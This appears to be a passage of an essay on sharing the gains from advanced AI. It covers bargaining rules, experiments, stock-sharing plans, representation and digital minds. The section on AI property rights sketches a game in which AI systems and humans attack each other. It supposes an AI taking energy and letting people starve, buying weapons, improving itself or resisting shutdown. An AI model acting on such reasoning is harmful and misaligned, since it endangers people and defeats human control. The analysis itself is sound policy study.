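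Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule extend easily to any number of parties. Nash's rule maximizes the product of everyone's gains, and the egalitarian rule makes everyone's gains equal. But the results can depend on how many parties there are. Suppose B splits into two halves, each with 400 people and a fallback of half a unit. Under linear utility, both rules give each of the three parties a gain of 330 units, so the two halves together get 661 instead of the 496 that B gets undivided. Under logarithmic utility, Nash's rule gives the halves a total of about 553 instead of 410. The egalitarian rule still gives them a total of 100, because it multiplies every party's holdings by the same factor.

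Some results for two parties do not hold for three or more. In these larger groups, an outcome in which everyone sacrifices equally may not exist, and Rachmilevitch shows that no scale-invariant rule can always guarantee each party the lower of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs.

In larger groups, some members may also be able to make a deal without the rest. The basic model assumes that everyone gets their fallback unless everyone agrees. But two of three countries might pool their computing power and leave out the third, and what each pair could achieve would then affect what its members could demand. Kalai and Samet (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the monotonic approach to cases where subgroups can act on their own.

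### Predictions, awards and fairness

Theorists disagree about what these rules are for. In the abstract of *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) present the axioms as ones that "describe the behavior of players". Narahari applies Nash's rule both to negotiation and to arbitration, where a neutral outsider chooses the outcome. An arbitrator who always picks the outcome that scores highest on a fixed measure of social gain satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing lower-scoring outcomes doesn't change which one scores highest.

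Rachmilevitch interprets scale invariance as a principle of justice. Suppose two people are dividing a pie, and one of them becomes willing to pay twice as much for every slice. On this interpretation, each person's share should stay the same, because nobody should profit from another person's weaker desire for the pie.

A scale-invariant rule can't take into account how much more one party needs the resources than the other. This is reasonable when the parties differ only in taste, but much less appealing when one needs the resources to survive and the other wants them for luxuries. The effect of risk aversion is also hard to defend as fair. If B accepts less because its people would starve without a deal, Nash's rule may predict the result correctly, but an arbitrator who applied it would be giving B a smaller share because it is desperate.

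### Which rule do people come closest to?

Experimenters can observe how much money people get but not how much they value it, so they usually treat money as if it were utility. When a prediction fails, the reason may be that this assumption was wrong. The stakes are also small, typically 10 to 30 dollars, euros or pounds for a whole session, so we can't infer from the results whether people would value a thousandfold increase in wealth the way logarithmic utility implies.

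Nydegger and Owen (1974) had pairs of people bargain face to face. In one test, described in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), two people divided a dollar, but one of them could not get more than 60 cents. Nash's rule predicts an even split with or without the cap. With the cap, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts 37.5 cents for the capped player and 62.5 for the other. Subjects split the dollar evenly in both cases, which favours Nash's rule, but an even split would also have been the obvious choice for people with no interest in either theory.

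Galeotti and colleagues ran a harder test, in which equality could cost money. They had 112 participants at the University of East Anglia play 22 games in changing pairs. In each game, the pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, and got nothing if they failed. In one series of games, two of the contracts paid 40 to one player and 120 to the other, each favoring a different player. The third paid both players the same amount, which varied from game to game.

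| Equal contract pays each player | Nash predicts | Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts | Pairs choosing the equal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | equal | equal | 95% |
| 70 | equal | equal | 83% |
| 60 | unequal | equal | 79% |
| 50 | unequal | equal | 46% |

If players care only about their own money, Nash's rule implies a sudden switch from the equal split to the 40–120 split as the equal payoffs fall from 70 to 60 each, because their product drops below 40 × 120 = 4,800. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule implies no switch. The gradual decline fits neither prediction, though Galeotti and colleagues note that it could fit both rules if some players dislike inequality and others care about the total.

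The experiment also produced evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the equal contract paid 50 and there were two unequal contracts, 46% of pairs chose the equal one. When the experimenters removed one of the unequal contracts, 32% did. The equal contract seems to have been more attractive when it was also a compromise between two extremes. Across all the games, 40% of pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal contracts and 35% when there was one, a modest difference that is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05).

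Duffy and colleagues tested the growing-options problem in fifteen sessions of ten students each. Buyers and sellers had two minutes to agree on a quantity and a payment, and they could not chat. The buyers had a budget of 30, 60 or 315 tokens. A larger budget makes more trades possible, but under Nash's rule the buyer's gain should rise and then fall as the budget grows.

| Buyer's budget | Buyer's gain under Nash's rule | Buyer's gain under the egalitarian rule | Average gain observed |
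|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

The egalitarian rule fits far better. Both sides tended to open with offers that favoured themselves, then moved towards equality as they bargained. But both fallbacks in this experiment were zero, so equal gains were also equal payoffs, and the results cannot show which people were aiming for.

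Navarro and Veszteg separated the two by varying the fallbacks. They had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Each pair had five minutes to chat and make offers. The 12 versions of the task differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how much tax each person paid, and how many hens each would get without a deal.

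When the two farms were identical, about 90% of pairs divided the hens equally. In another version, one person's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, and each person's fallback was 30 hens. A scale-invariant rule such as Nash's would give each person 75 hens, because doubling the value of one person's hens only changes the units in which that person's payoff is measured. Equalizing gains over the fallback would give 90 hens to the person with the less productive hens. The most common agreement gave that person 100, which made the two people's earnings equal.

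Some people chose equal division even when it cost them money. In one version, the favoured participant could earn 180 by walking away, while an equal division would pay each participant 100. More than half of the agreements in that version gave someone less than their fallback, which all three bargaining rules forbid. But equal division became rare when it would have cost the favoured participant 62% or more of their fallback.

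Overall, equal payoffs were the most common result. The deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements on average. Under this rule, the parties split the total equally unless that would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest. The egalitarian rule came next, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules fit poorly.

Deal-me-out would give A and B 500 units each in the running example. If A could instead produce 700 units alone, deal-me-out would give it 700, while an equal split of the surplus would give it 849.5. Under deal-me-out, A would then do no worse than it could alone, but B would get everything the deal added.

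## In what unit should the gains be divided?

When one person's hens laid more eggs than the other's, Navarro and Veszteg's participants could equalize hens or earnings, but not both. A and B would face the same problem in an AI settlement, where they could divide money, shares in AI companies, computing power or votes. An equal split of one may leave the others very unequal.

### Welfare, resources or capabilities?

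The economist Amartya Sen named the philosophical version of the problem in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?" One answer is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go by their own standards. Suppose A's people have acquired a taste for luxury and need twice as many units as B's to be equally satisfied. If we ignore the different sizes of the two populations, equal welfare gives A 667 of the 1,000 units and B 333. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1981 that it seems unfair to give B less because A chose to cultivate expensive tastes.

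Dworkin proposed equalizing resources instead. He imagined shipwrecked people bidding for everything on an island, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. People with expensive tastes have to pay for them out of their own share.

But people also have unequal needs. If B's people are often ill and need twice as many units as A's people to live equally well, an equal split leaves them much worse off. Dworkin proposed compensating people as if they had bought insurance before knowing their own risk of disability, which requires guessing how much insurance they would have bought.

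Sen preferred to look at capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished or moving around freely. On this view B's illness justifies a larger share, but A's taste for luxury does not. Sen also distrusted reports of satisfaction, because people who have long lived with hardship may learn to be content with little. But his approach doesn't produce a single number unless someone decides which capabilities count and how much health, for example, is worth compared with a voice in politics.

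I think resources have a practical advantage over utility when the parties distrust each other, because B can exaggerate its unhappiness more easily than A can hide a data centre. The choice of utility scale can also change the shares a lot, as it did under the egalitarian bargaining rule. Needs can still affect how many resources each side gets, provided that outsiders can check them, as they can with disease rates.

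### Seven possible units

| Unit | What it measures | Who could verify it | Can holders trade it? | Does it keep its value as AI advances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Power to buy whatever is for sale | Banks, tax authorities | Yes | A fixed sum shrinks relative to a growing economy |
| Welfare | How well life goes for someone | Nobody directly; surveys rely on honest answers | No | Yes, but people may get used to their gains |
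| Company equity | A claim on one company's future profits | Auditors, share registries | Usually, after any waiting period | Only if that company keeps making profits |
| Computing power | Capacity to train and run AI | Inspectors of chips and data centres | Yes, by renting it out | Chips become obsolete; a percentage of all capacity does not |
| Access to models | Permission to use particular AI systems | The provider, and users who test it | Usually not | Only if it covers newer models |
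| Political control | Power to make or block decisions | Anyone who can read the rules, though informal influence is harder to see | Usually not | Probably rises as more depends on each decision |
| Land and energy in space | Room and power for future production | Satellite trackers can see use, but no registry settles ownership | Not reliably | Could become enormous or stay near zero |

Money lets people buy what they need, but setting a fixed payment requires guessing the size of the gains in advance. A payment funded by a tax can grow with the industry. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has said it was exploring a "digital dividend" of this kind.

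How much the public receives also depends on what the government taxes. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of it from non-cash accounting changes. A 5% share of revenue would have paid the public about $814 million, while a 5% share of net profit would have paid nothing.

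### Three plans to share company stock

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the 50% rises compound, a hundredfold rise in value would allow 11 additions and bring the fund's stake to 27%. The board could also choose to add nothing, which would leave the stake at 5%.

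Elon Musk responded by recommending that Anthropic give shares directly to the public, and promised one share of SpaceX, his rocket, satellite and AI company, to every child in America. In November he doubled the pledge to two shares. In December, SpaceX would give one new share to every active Trump Account, a federal investment account for Americans under 18. Musk would match it from his own holdings in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer them. *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every US child* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that he also promised another share every year.

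Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that each leading American AI company give the US government 5% of its stock. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* describes a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. The article says the plan would probably need approval from Congress. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had indicated they would take part.

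| | Anthropic's fund | SpaceX shares | Altman's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the stock | A company that Anthropic wholly owns | Children, through Trump Accounts | A US government fund |
| Income for the public | Whatever grants or payments the fund makes | Dividends, if any, and the proceeds of a sale | Possible yearly payments |
| Control for the public | None | Negligible | Indirect, through the government |
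| Exposure to risk | One company | One company | Several companies in one industry |
| Status in December 2026 | Announced, subject to stockholder approval | First transfer due this month | Discussed but not adopted |

The SpaceX plan gives every eligible child two shares, but this divides only about 1% of the company. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America* puts Musk's holding at 6.4 billion shares, or 48.4%, which implies about 13.2 billion shares in total. The plan would distribute about 140 million of them across 70 million accounts. Each child's two shares were worth $255 at the closing price on 25 November. SpaceX is issuing its half of the gift as new stock, so all existing shareholders contribute to that half by ending up with a slightly smaller stake.

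None of the plans is likely to provide much income soon. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future", so its fund may have to sell stock to give money away. For Altman's plan, Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* starts with $800 billion of stock in six companies. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $400 a year for each American.

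A claim on profits also does not have to come with any say over the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, in a class that carries a right to profits but no general vote. The founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four.

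The public would have no vote over Anthropic's fund either. Boston 25 News notes that the fund is a limited liability company, so it has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and is exempt from the rule that foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment. But it can pay individuals directly, which a charity could not do as freely. Elected officials would have more say under Altman's plan, but they would also have a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial stake in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model.

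Stock prices can also change a lot before anyone receives anything. SpaceX fell 14%, from $147.96 on the day of Musk's first pledge to $127.44 five weeks later. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading opened on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026), so 5% would have been worth about $100 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, put its value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, which would make 5% worth $75 billion. The Korea Times report on Musk's pledge gives $54 billion, so anyone promising "5%" needs to specify which shares are counted.

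AI stock does offer some insurance against falling wages. If AI replaces workers and AI companies keep the profits, the stock will rise as wages fall. But competition could pass most of the gains to customers through lower prices, or the profits could go to companies outside the fund. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would therefore also invest in businesses that use AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

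Hill and Menke go further and would have the government borrow $24 trillion over ten years to buy funds that track the whole stock market. They expect $21 trillion to remain after the principal is repaid, but that figure leaves out interest. With the 10% return and 4.5% interest rate they assume, the remainder would be closer to $10 trillion. If stocks returned less than the interest rate, taxpayers would lose money.

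### Computing power and access to models

In a 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, Altman suggested that instead of a basic income, everyone might receive a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model. They could use, sell or donate their share. Someone with a good idea could use it to pursue that idea without persuading an investor.

The value of such a share would depend on its terms. Suppose B receives half of today's computing capacity as a fixed number of chips, and the world's capacity then doubles every year. After five years B would hold 1/64 of the total, even if every chip still worked. A right to half of all capacity would not shrink this way, but someone would have to keep paying for new chips and electricity. Location would matter too, because B's half would be worth little in a crisis if the data centres were in A's territory and A could switch them off.

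Access to a model costs the recipient less and gives it less independence. Anthropic, for example, has offered free Claude plans to 10,000 scientists. It says that it verifies the lead researchers and that the plans last up to a year. The scientists get useful work from the model but own nothing they could sell or keep.

A provider or government can also withdraw access overnight. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' use of its models. According to Hindustan Times, the company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut everyone out until the government lifted the restrictions. If B had accepted access as its whole share of the gains, it would have received nothing during that time.

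### Control and resources in space

Political control differs from the other units because growth does not create more of it. A thousandfold larger economy can give both A and B more food and energy, but their shares of the votes in a joint institution still add up to 100%. With 50.1% of the votes, A could win every majority decision, so the other 49.9% might give B no power at all. B may do better with fewer votes and a veto over the decisions that affect it most, such as changes to the settlement.

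Resources in space could grow enormously, but they are hard to value now. On 25 November, US regulators approved SpaceX's plan to put a million data-centre satellites in orbit. Musk claimed the same day that if the company made life multiplanetary and harnessed a millionth of the Sun's energy, it would be worth about a million times the current world economy. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026) quotes him calling these goals "absurdly difficult".

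A and B could agree today to take half of that energy each, or to auction future claims to it. But the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming sovereignty in space and has no rule for dividing sunlight. A split measured in energy would also leave out some losses. The American Astronomical Society warned that SpaceX's satellites would make the night sky harder to study and enjoy, and a larger share of the energy would not restore it.

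### Dividing several goods at once

Negotiators can use more than one unit. Suppose the 1,000 units consist of 500 units of computing power and 500 of consumer goods. A values each unit of computing power at 3 points and each unit of goods at 1, while B values them the other way round. If they split both equally, each gets 1,000 points. If A takes all the computing power and B takes all the goods, each gets 1,500. Both gain by their own measure, so nobody has to compare A's points with B's.

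This is an advantage, but the parties could get the same result by splitting both goods equally and then trading. They need a package deal mainly for things they cannot easily trade later, such as votes, vetoes and access to models.

Giving up a good entirely is also risky when its value may change. B does better with the exchange than with the equal split only as long as it values computing power at less than 3 points a unit. If B later came to value computing power at 10 points a unit, its 500 units of goods would still be worth 1,500 points, but the equal split would have been worth 3,250. By then, A might have used the computing power to become strong enough to ignore B's complaints.

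Dividing more goods also gives the parties more to argue about. With all seven units in the table, they would have to settle seven divisions and weigh 21 pairs of goods against each other. A common price list would reduce the 21 comparisons to six relative prices, but welfare and vetoes have no market price. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it wanted something it planned to give up, to get more in return.

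I would therefore keep the list short. A percentage of the whole economy's income would cover most of what A and B could later buy from each other and would not depend on one company or one generation of chips. They could then bargain separately over the few things income might not buy, above all B's access to current models and B's veto over changes to the deal.

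## Who counts as a party to the settlement?

So far A and B have each bargained as if they were one person. But A has 200 people and B has 800, and a government can sign a deal that is good for the country but bad for many of its people. The deal could also hurt people in countries that took no part in the talks.

The word "party" covers three roles. Negotiators write the terms. Beneficiaries are the people, or other beings, whose gains and losses count in judging whether a deal leaves everyone better off. Veto holders can stop the deal by refusing it. A child can be a beneficiary without negotiating anything, and Anthropic's stockholders can block its Public Benefit Fund even though the company wrote the terms.

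In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They treat the right to a say in governing the technology separately, though they think people probably have that right too.

### When a country gains and its citizens lose

Suppose A's 9 units belong to 20 owners, who hold 5.4 units between them, and 180 workers, who hold 0.02 units each. An equal split of the surplus raises A's total to 504 units. AI then replaces the workers, each worker's holdings fall to 0.01 units, and the owners keep the other 502.2. Both countries are much richer, so the settlement is a Pareto improvement among countries, but it isn't one among people because each of the 180 workers has lost half of what they had.

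Restoring the workers' losses would take 1.8 units, less than 0.4% of A's total. The settlement could require A to protect every citizen's current standard of living, but outsiders would have to check that A complied, and governments tend to resist that.

Almost any settlement would fail a strict test for individuals, because among more than eight billion people it will make someone worse off, if only a few people whose skills lose their value. Drexler's looser standard, under which almost no one loses, avoids this problem but leaves open how many losers are acceptable.

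### Governments, companies or people?

The simplest settlement would be between the leading AI powers. Two governments can agree faster than two hundred, and no deal will work if the countries with the most advanced AI stay out of it. But the United States and China together have only 21% of the world's people, according to Worldometer's *Most Populous Countries*. Suppose a third country, C, has half a unit, all of it earned by selling goods to A. If A automates and stops buying, C loses everything, and a test applied only to A and B would not count that loss. Fung and Gray describe the general problem that democracies give votes to the people in their territory, which leaves outsiders with no democratic way to influence decisions that profoundly affect them.

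Making every state a party would cover nearly everyone, through governments that already have diplomats, courts and tax systems. But some of those governments don't represent their people, and a ruler could sign for a whole country and keep its share.

AI companies may need to join the negotiations because they control the models and know what the models can do, but they have a weaker claim to a share of the gains. A company's gains go to its owners, workers and customers, so a settlement that already counts those people would count some of them twice if it also counted the company. A company can also set up subsidiaries, each of which might claim a share.

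Individuals have the strongest claim to be beneficiaries, since they are the ones who go hungry or fall ill. They can't all negotiate, so someone has to represent them, and the representatives may have other interests.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that this is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide.

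Suppose country A can build its data centres at home, or build them abroad and use up country C's water. C's people should have a vote only if A chooses to build abroad, because only then does the decision affect them. But we would need to know the result before deciding whether to include them, and including them may change it.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. He later accepted much of this conclusion. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) argues that an ideal democracy would limit what people can vote on, but not who can vote. Including everyone seems excessive for a decision about a village road, but much less so for a settlement that could change how people throughout the world earn a living.

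It may still seem wrong for someone who would barely notice the settlement to have the same vote as someone who would lose a livelihood. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses several ways to weight votes. One makes each person's voting weight proportional to how much the decision affects them. Another gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them spread it across decisions as they like. Proportional weights bring back Goodin's problem, since we can't measure people's stakes without predicting what they will decide. Letting people spread their own votes avoids this problem, and it discourages exaggeration because a vote used on one decision is not available for another.

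### People who don't exist yet

A settlement over AI could shape the world for centuries, but future people can't negotiate or refuse. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. A familiar argument supports a similar claim. Any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations each possible settlement would produce different people. Nobody alive in 2300 could say that another settlement would have been better for them, because they would not have been born under it.

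The Pareto test has the same gap, because it compares how well off each person is in two outcomes, and some people would exist in only one of them. Few people accept that we can therefore ignore the future. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a strict version of this reasoning would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

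A settlement could set aside a share for whoever is alive later, with a trustee to manage it. The size of that share is harder to decide. If 100 generations had equal claims to the 1,000 units, each would get 10, which is what A and B have now. The present generation would gain nothing unless the reserve could grow.

### Equal shares per country or per person?

Now suppose the 1,000 units go to the whole world. The United Nations has 193 member states, so equal shares per state would give each about 5.2 units. Equal shares per person would produce very different results. The figures below use Worldometer's 2026 population estimates, except for Ghana, where they use 2025 figures from INED's *Projections by countries*.

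| Country | Population (millions) | Units with equal shares per state | Units with equal shares per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 5.2 | 177.9 |
| China | 1,413 | 5.2 | 170.2 |
| United States | 349 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
| Nigeria | 242 | 5.2 | 29.2 |
| Japan | 122 | 5.2 | 14.7 |
| Ghana | 35 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Countries with fewer than about 43 million people get more from equal shares per state than from equal shares per person. A country of 10,000 people, roughly the population of Tuvalu, would get 5.2 units under the first rule and about 0.0012 under the second. The ten most populous countries have 56.6% of the world's people, according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, but would get only 5.2% of the units under equal shares per state.

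Equal shares per state also reward countries for splitting up, as Nash's rule rewarded B for bargaining as two halves. If India split into 28 countries, one for each of its states, they would get 127 units in total. If the 27 members of the European Union merged, their combined share would fall from 140 units to 6.

Equal shares per person remove those incentives but create a reason to have, or report, more people. Worldometer puts India at 17.8% of the world's population, while an official Indian projection for 2025 in Wikipedia's *List of countries and dependencies by population* puts it at 17.2%. The difference is worth about 6 units, more than Ghana's share. Real population changes would also shift the shares, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo is growing by 3.2% a year and Japan is shrinking by 0.55%. Basing shares on populations at a past date would remove the incentive to grow,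 but children born later would have to rely on their parents' shares.

### AI systems that can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if some AI systems had interests that mattered morally in their own right. They call such systems digital minds. Anyone with enough hardware could copy one quickly and exactly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.

Suppose a settlement gives one unit to each of the 1,000 people in A and B, then divides the same 1,000 units equally among humans and digital minds. If there is one digital mind at first and the number doubles every month, there will be 1,024 after ten months, and humans will have 494 units between them. After 17 months, humans will have fewer than 8 units, less than the 10 they have today. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that equal payments under a universal basic income would fall towards what a digital mind needs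 to survive, which could be far too little for a human.

Measuring welfare doesn't solve this, because some digital minds could be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans do. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. It might also have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist.

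Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is worth the same to each, a rule that maximizes total welfare would give all the energy to digital minds, because it would sustain them for 120 times as many months of life. A rule that equalizes welfare would give each human 120 times as much energy as each digital mind. That protects humans for longer, but in a population of 1,000 humans and a million digital minds, the humans would still get only about 11% of the energy.

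*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The two cases call for different remedies, because limits on copying can control the number of claims but not the size of a single mind's claim.

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by asking what we would do if humans could have a baby every few minutes. We would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, or ration permits. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Resources could be shared in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, asks whether an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself is one agent or eighteen. If all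 eighteen split one share, copying brings no extra resources and the answer matters less. But after a few years of different work and memories, the copies could reasonably object to getting an eighteenth of a share each.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would lose almost nothing by accepting this, and humans could still be very rich if the total were large enough. In the running example, the total is only 1,000 units, so humans would get 0.1 units, a hundredth of what they have now. They would gain only if the total exceeded 100,000 units. They would also need some assurance that the digital majority would keep to the deal. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most digital minds to support it, but they acknowledge that engineering someone's consent may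 be wrong.

### Property and contracts for AI

AI systems could also take part in the economy without receiving a guaranteed share. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The proposal does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because its main purpose is to protect humans.

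In one model, humans and AI systems each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side no matter what the other does, so both attack. Promising not to shut AI systems down is unlikely to help, since humans lose something by keeping the promise and may later break it. Contracts are different because both sides gain from each trade. A side that attacks gives up all future trades, and if those are valuable enough, peace becomes the better choice for each side as long as it expects peace from the other.

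This requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers for the same reason. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need, it may do better by taking the energy and letting them starve. Mohseni's model has a similar condition, that AI must either need humans or fear them. The proposal is therefore least reliable when AI is most capable and competes with humans for resources.

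AI systems could also use their wealth to buy weapons or improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would make AI systems' rights conditional on the systems not becoming more dangerous, and they argue that fines can deter an AI with property because it has something to lose. Fines work only while courts can collect them. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They leave voting rights open, noting that foreign companies can enforce contracts without a vote.

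Another objection is that the power to take something doesn't create a right to it. We don't let thieves keep what they steal just because they are good at stealing. *Beyond Control*, a LessWrong post that defends the proposal, replies that we might well bargain with thieves who were as powerful as the government. This explains why humans might agree to such a deal, but a fair share for AI would need a separate argument.

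### What each extra veto costs

Giving more parties a veto protects them, but it also lets each of them hold out for a larger share. Suppose C, with its half unit, can block the settlement between A and B. An equal split of the surplus then gives A about 339 units, B 331 and C 330. C's veto reduces A's and B's shares by about 165 units each, even if C adds nothing to what they can produce. If C waits until the other two have committed themselves, it could demand nearly everything, since A and B would still be slightly better off than with no deal.

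If the 193 UN members hold 10 units between them today, and each has a veto and an equal share of the surplus, each would gain about 5.1 units, which is almost the same as equal shares per state. The choice of who has a veto can therefore largely determine the shares.

More vetoes also make failure more likely. If each of two governments has a 99% chance of accepting, and their decisions are independent, the deal has a 98% chance of going through. With 193 governments, the chance falls to 14%.

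The settlement could instead take effect once enough countries have joined, with shares held for those that join later. C could then no longer block the deal, but it would have little power to resist bad terms. A narrower veto would let C object only if it could show an independent panel that the deal would leave it worse off than today. A and B could then resolve the objection by giving C the half unit it would otherwise lose, whereas an unrestricted veto would have brought C 330 units.

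## Should shares follow today's wealth and power?

A country that can block a settlement will want to keep at least what it has, and may also want the same share of the new resources as it has of the old ones. Economists use the term "grandfathering" for basing future shares on present holdings, and governments have handed out rights to emit greenhouse gases this way.

An AI settlement could use grandfathering in three ways:

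- A guaranteed floor lets everyone keep at least what they have now. This is the Pareto test with today's holdings as the baseline, so it leaves 990 of the 1,000 units open.
- Proportional shares divide the whole total in the ratio of today's holdings, so A gets 900 units and B gets 100.
- Capability shares depend on what each party can do, measured by something like computing power or military strength. If A has 99% of the computing power, it gets 990 units and B gets 10.

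Proportional shares leave a party below its floor only if the total shrinks, but capability shares can do so even when it grows. If B had less than 0.1% of the computing power, for example, it would get less than the 1 unit it has today.

### What would real countries get?

| | Population, 2026 | Output at market exchange rates, 2026 | Output adjusted for local prices, 2025 | AI computing power supplied since 2022 |
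|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 25.7% | about 15% | 72% |
| China | 17.0% | 16.7% | 19.6% | about 10% |
| Everyone else | 78.8% | 57.5% | about 65% | about 18% |

The population shares come from Worldometer. For output at exchange rates, Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections of $123.6 trillion for the world and $31.8 trillion for the United States. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives $20.7 trillion for China. Adjusting for local prices puts China ahead, with a share of 19.6% according to Statistics Times (2025). The US share is derived from Bostrom (2025), *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on where AI development happens, and are estimates based on customs and production data.

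Each percentage point is worth 10 of the 1,000 units, so the United States would get 42 units by population, 257 by output at exchange rates and 720 by computing power. India would get 178 units by population but only 36 by output, fewer than Germany's 43. Europe would do badly if shares followed computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon–Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

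Output data already exist for most countries, which is one argument for grandfathering. However, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) has no usable figures for Syria since 2011 or Eritrea since 2020. It also reports that the estimate of Nigeria's 2019 output rose by 40.8% when statisticians updated their methods and counted more of the informal and digital economy. If shares had followed output, that revision would have raised Nigeria's share by about 40% without any increase in production.

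Computing power is much harder to count. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, estimates China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A separate estimate based on what Chinese models need was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is within an order of magnitude. One reason for the uncertainty is smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025.

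The parties would also have to decide whether to assign computing power by where the chips are, who uses them, or who owns them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its computing power abroad. Counting by user would therefore give China about 25% more computing power than counting by location. Counting by owner would give yet another result, since five American companies own about 71% of the world's total.

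### Why powerful parties might sign

Under grandfathering, no powerful party loses what it has, people can rely on their existing property, and those who could block a deal have a reason to accept it. These are good arguments for a guaranteed floor, but they don't justify giving A 900 units. A would still be far better off with 504 units than with the 9 it has now.

A might still reject 504 units if it could do better without a deal, but its present wealth may be a poor guide to whether it could. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output but a much larger share of its AI computing power. If it expected to capture most of what AI produces, it could reject a quarter of the gains as too little.

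The argument from expectations is also limited. People in A may have bought houses or planned their retirement expecting to keep their 9 units, but few have made plans that depend on getting another 891. Investors in AI companies are an exception, because they have already paid for future profits. Taking all of those profits in a settlement would break a promise to them, but keeping that promise does not require giving A 90% of everything.

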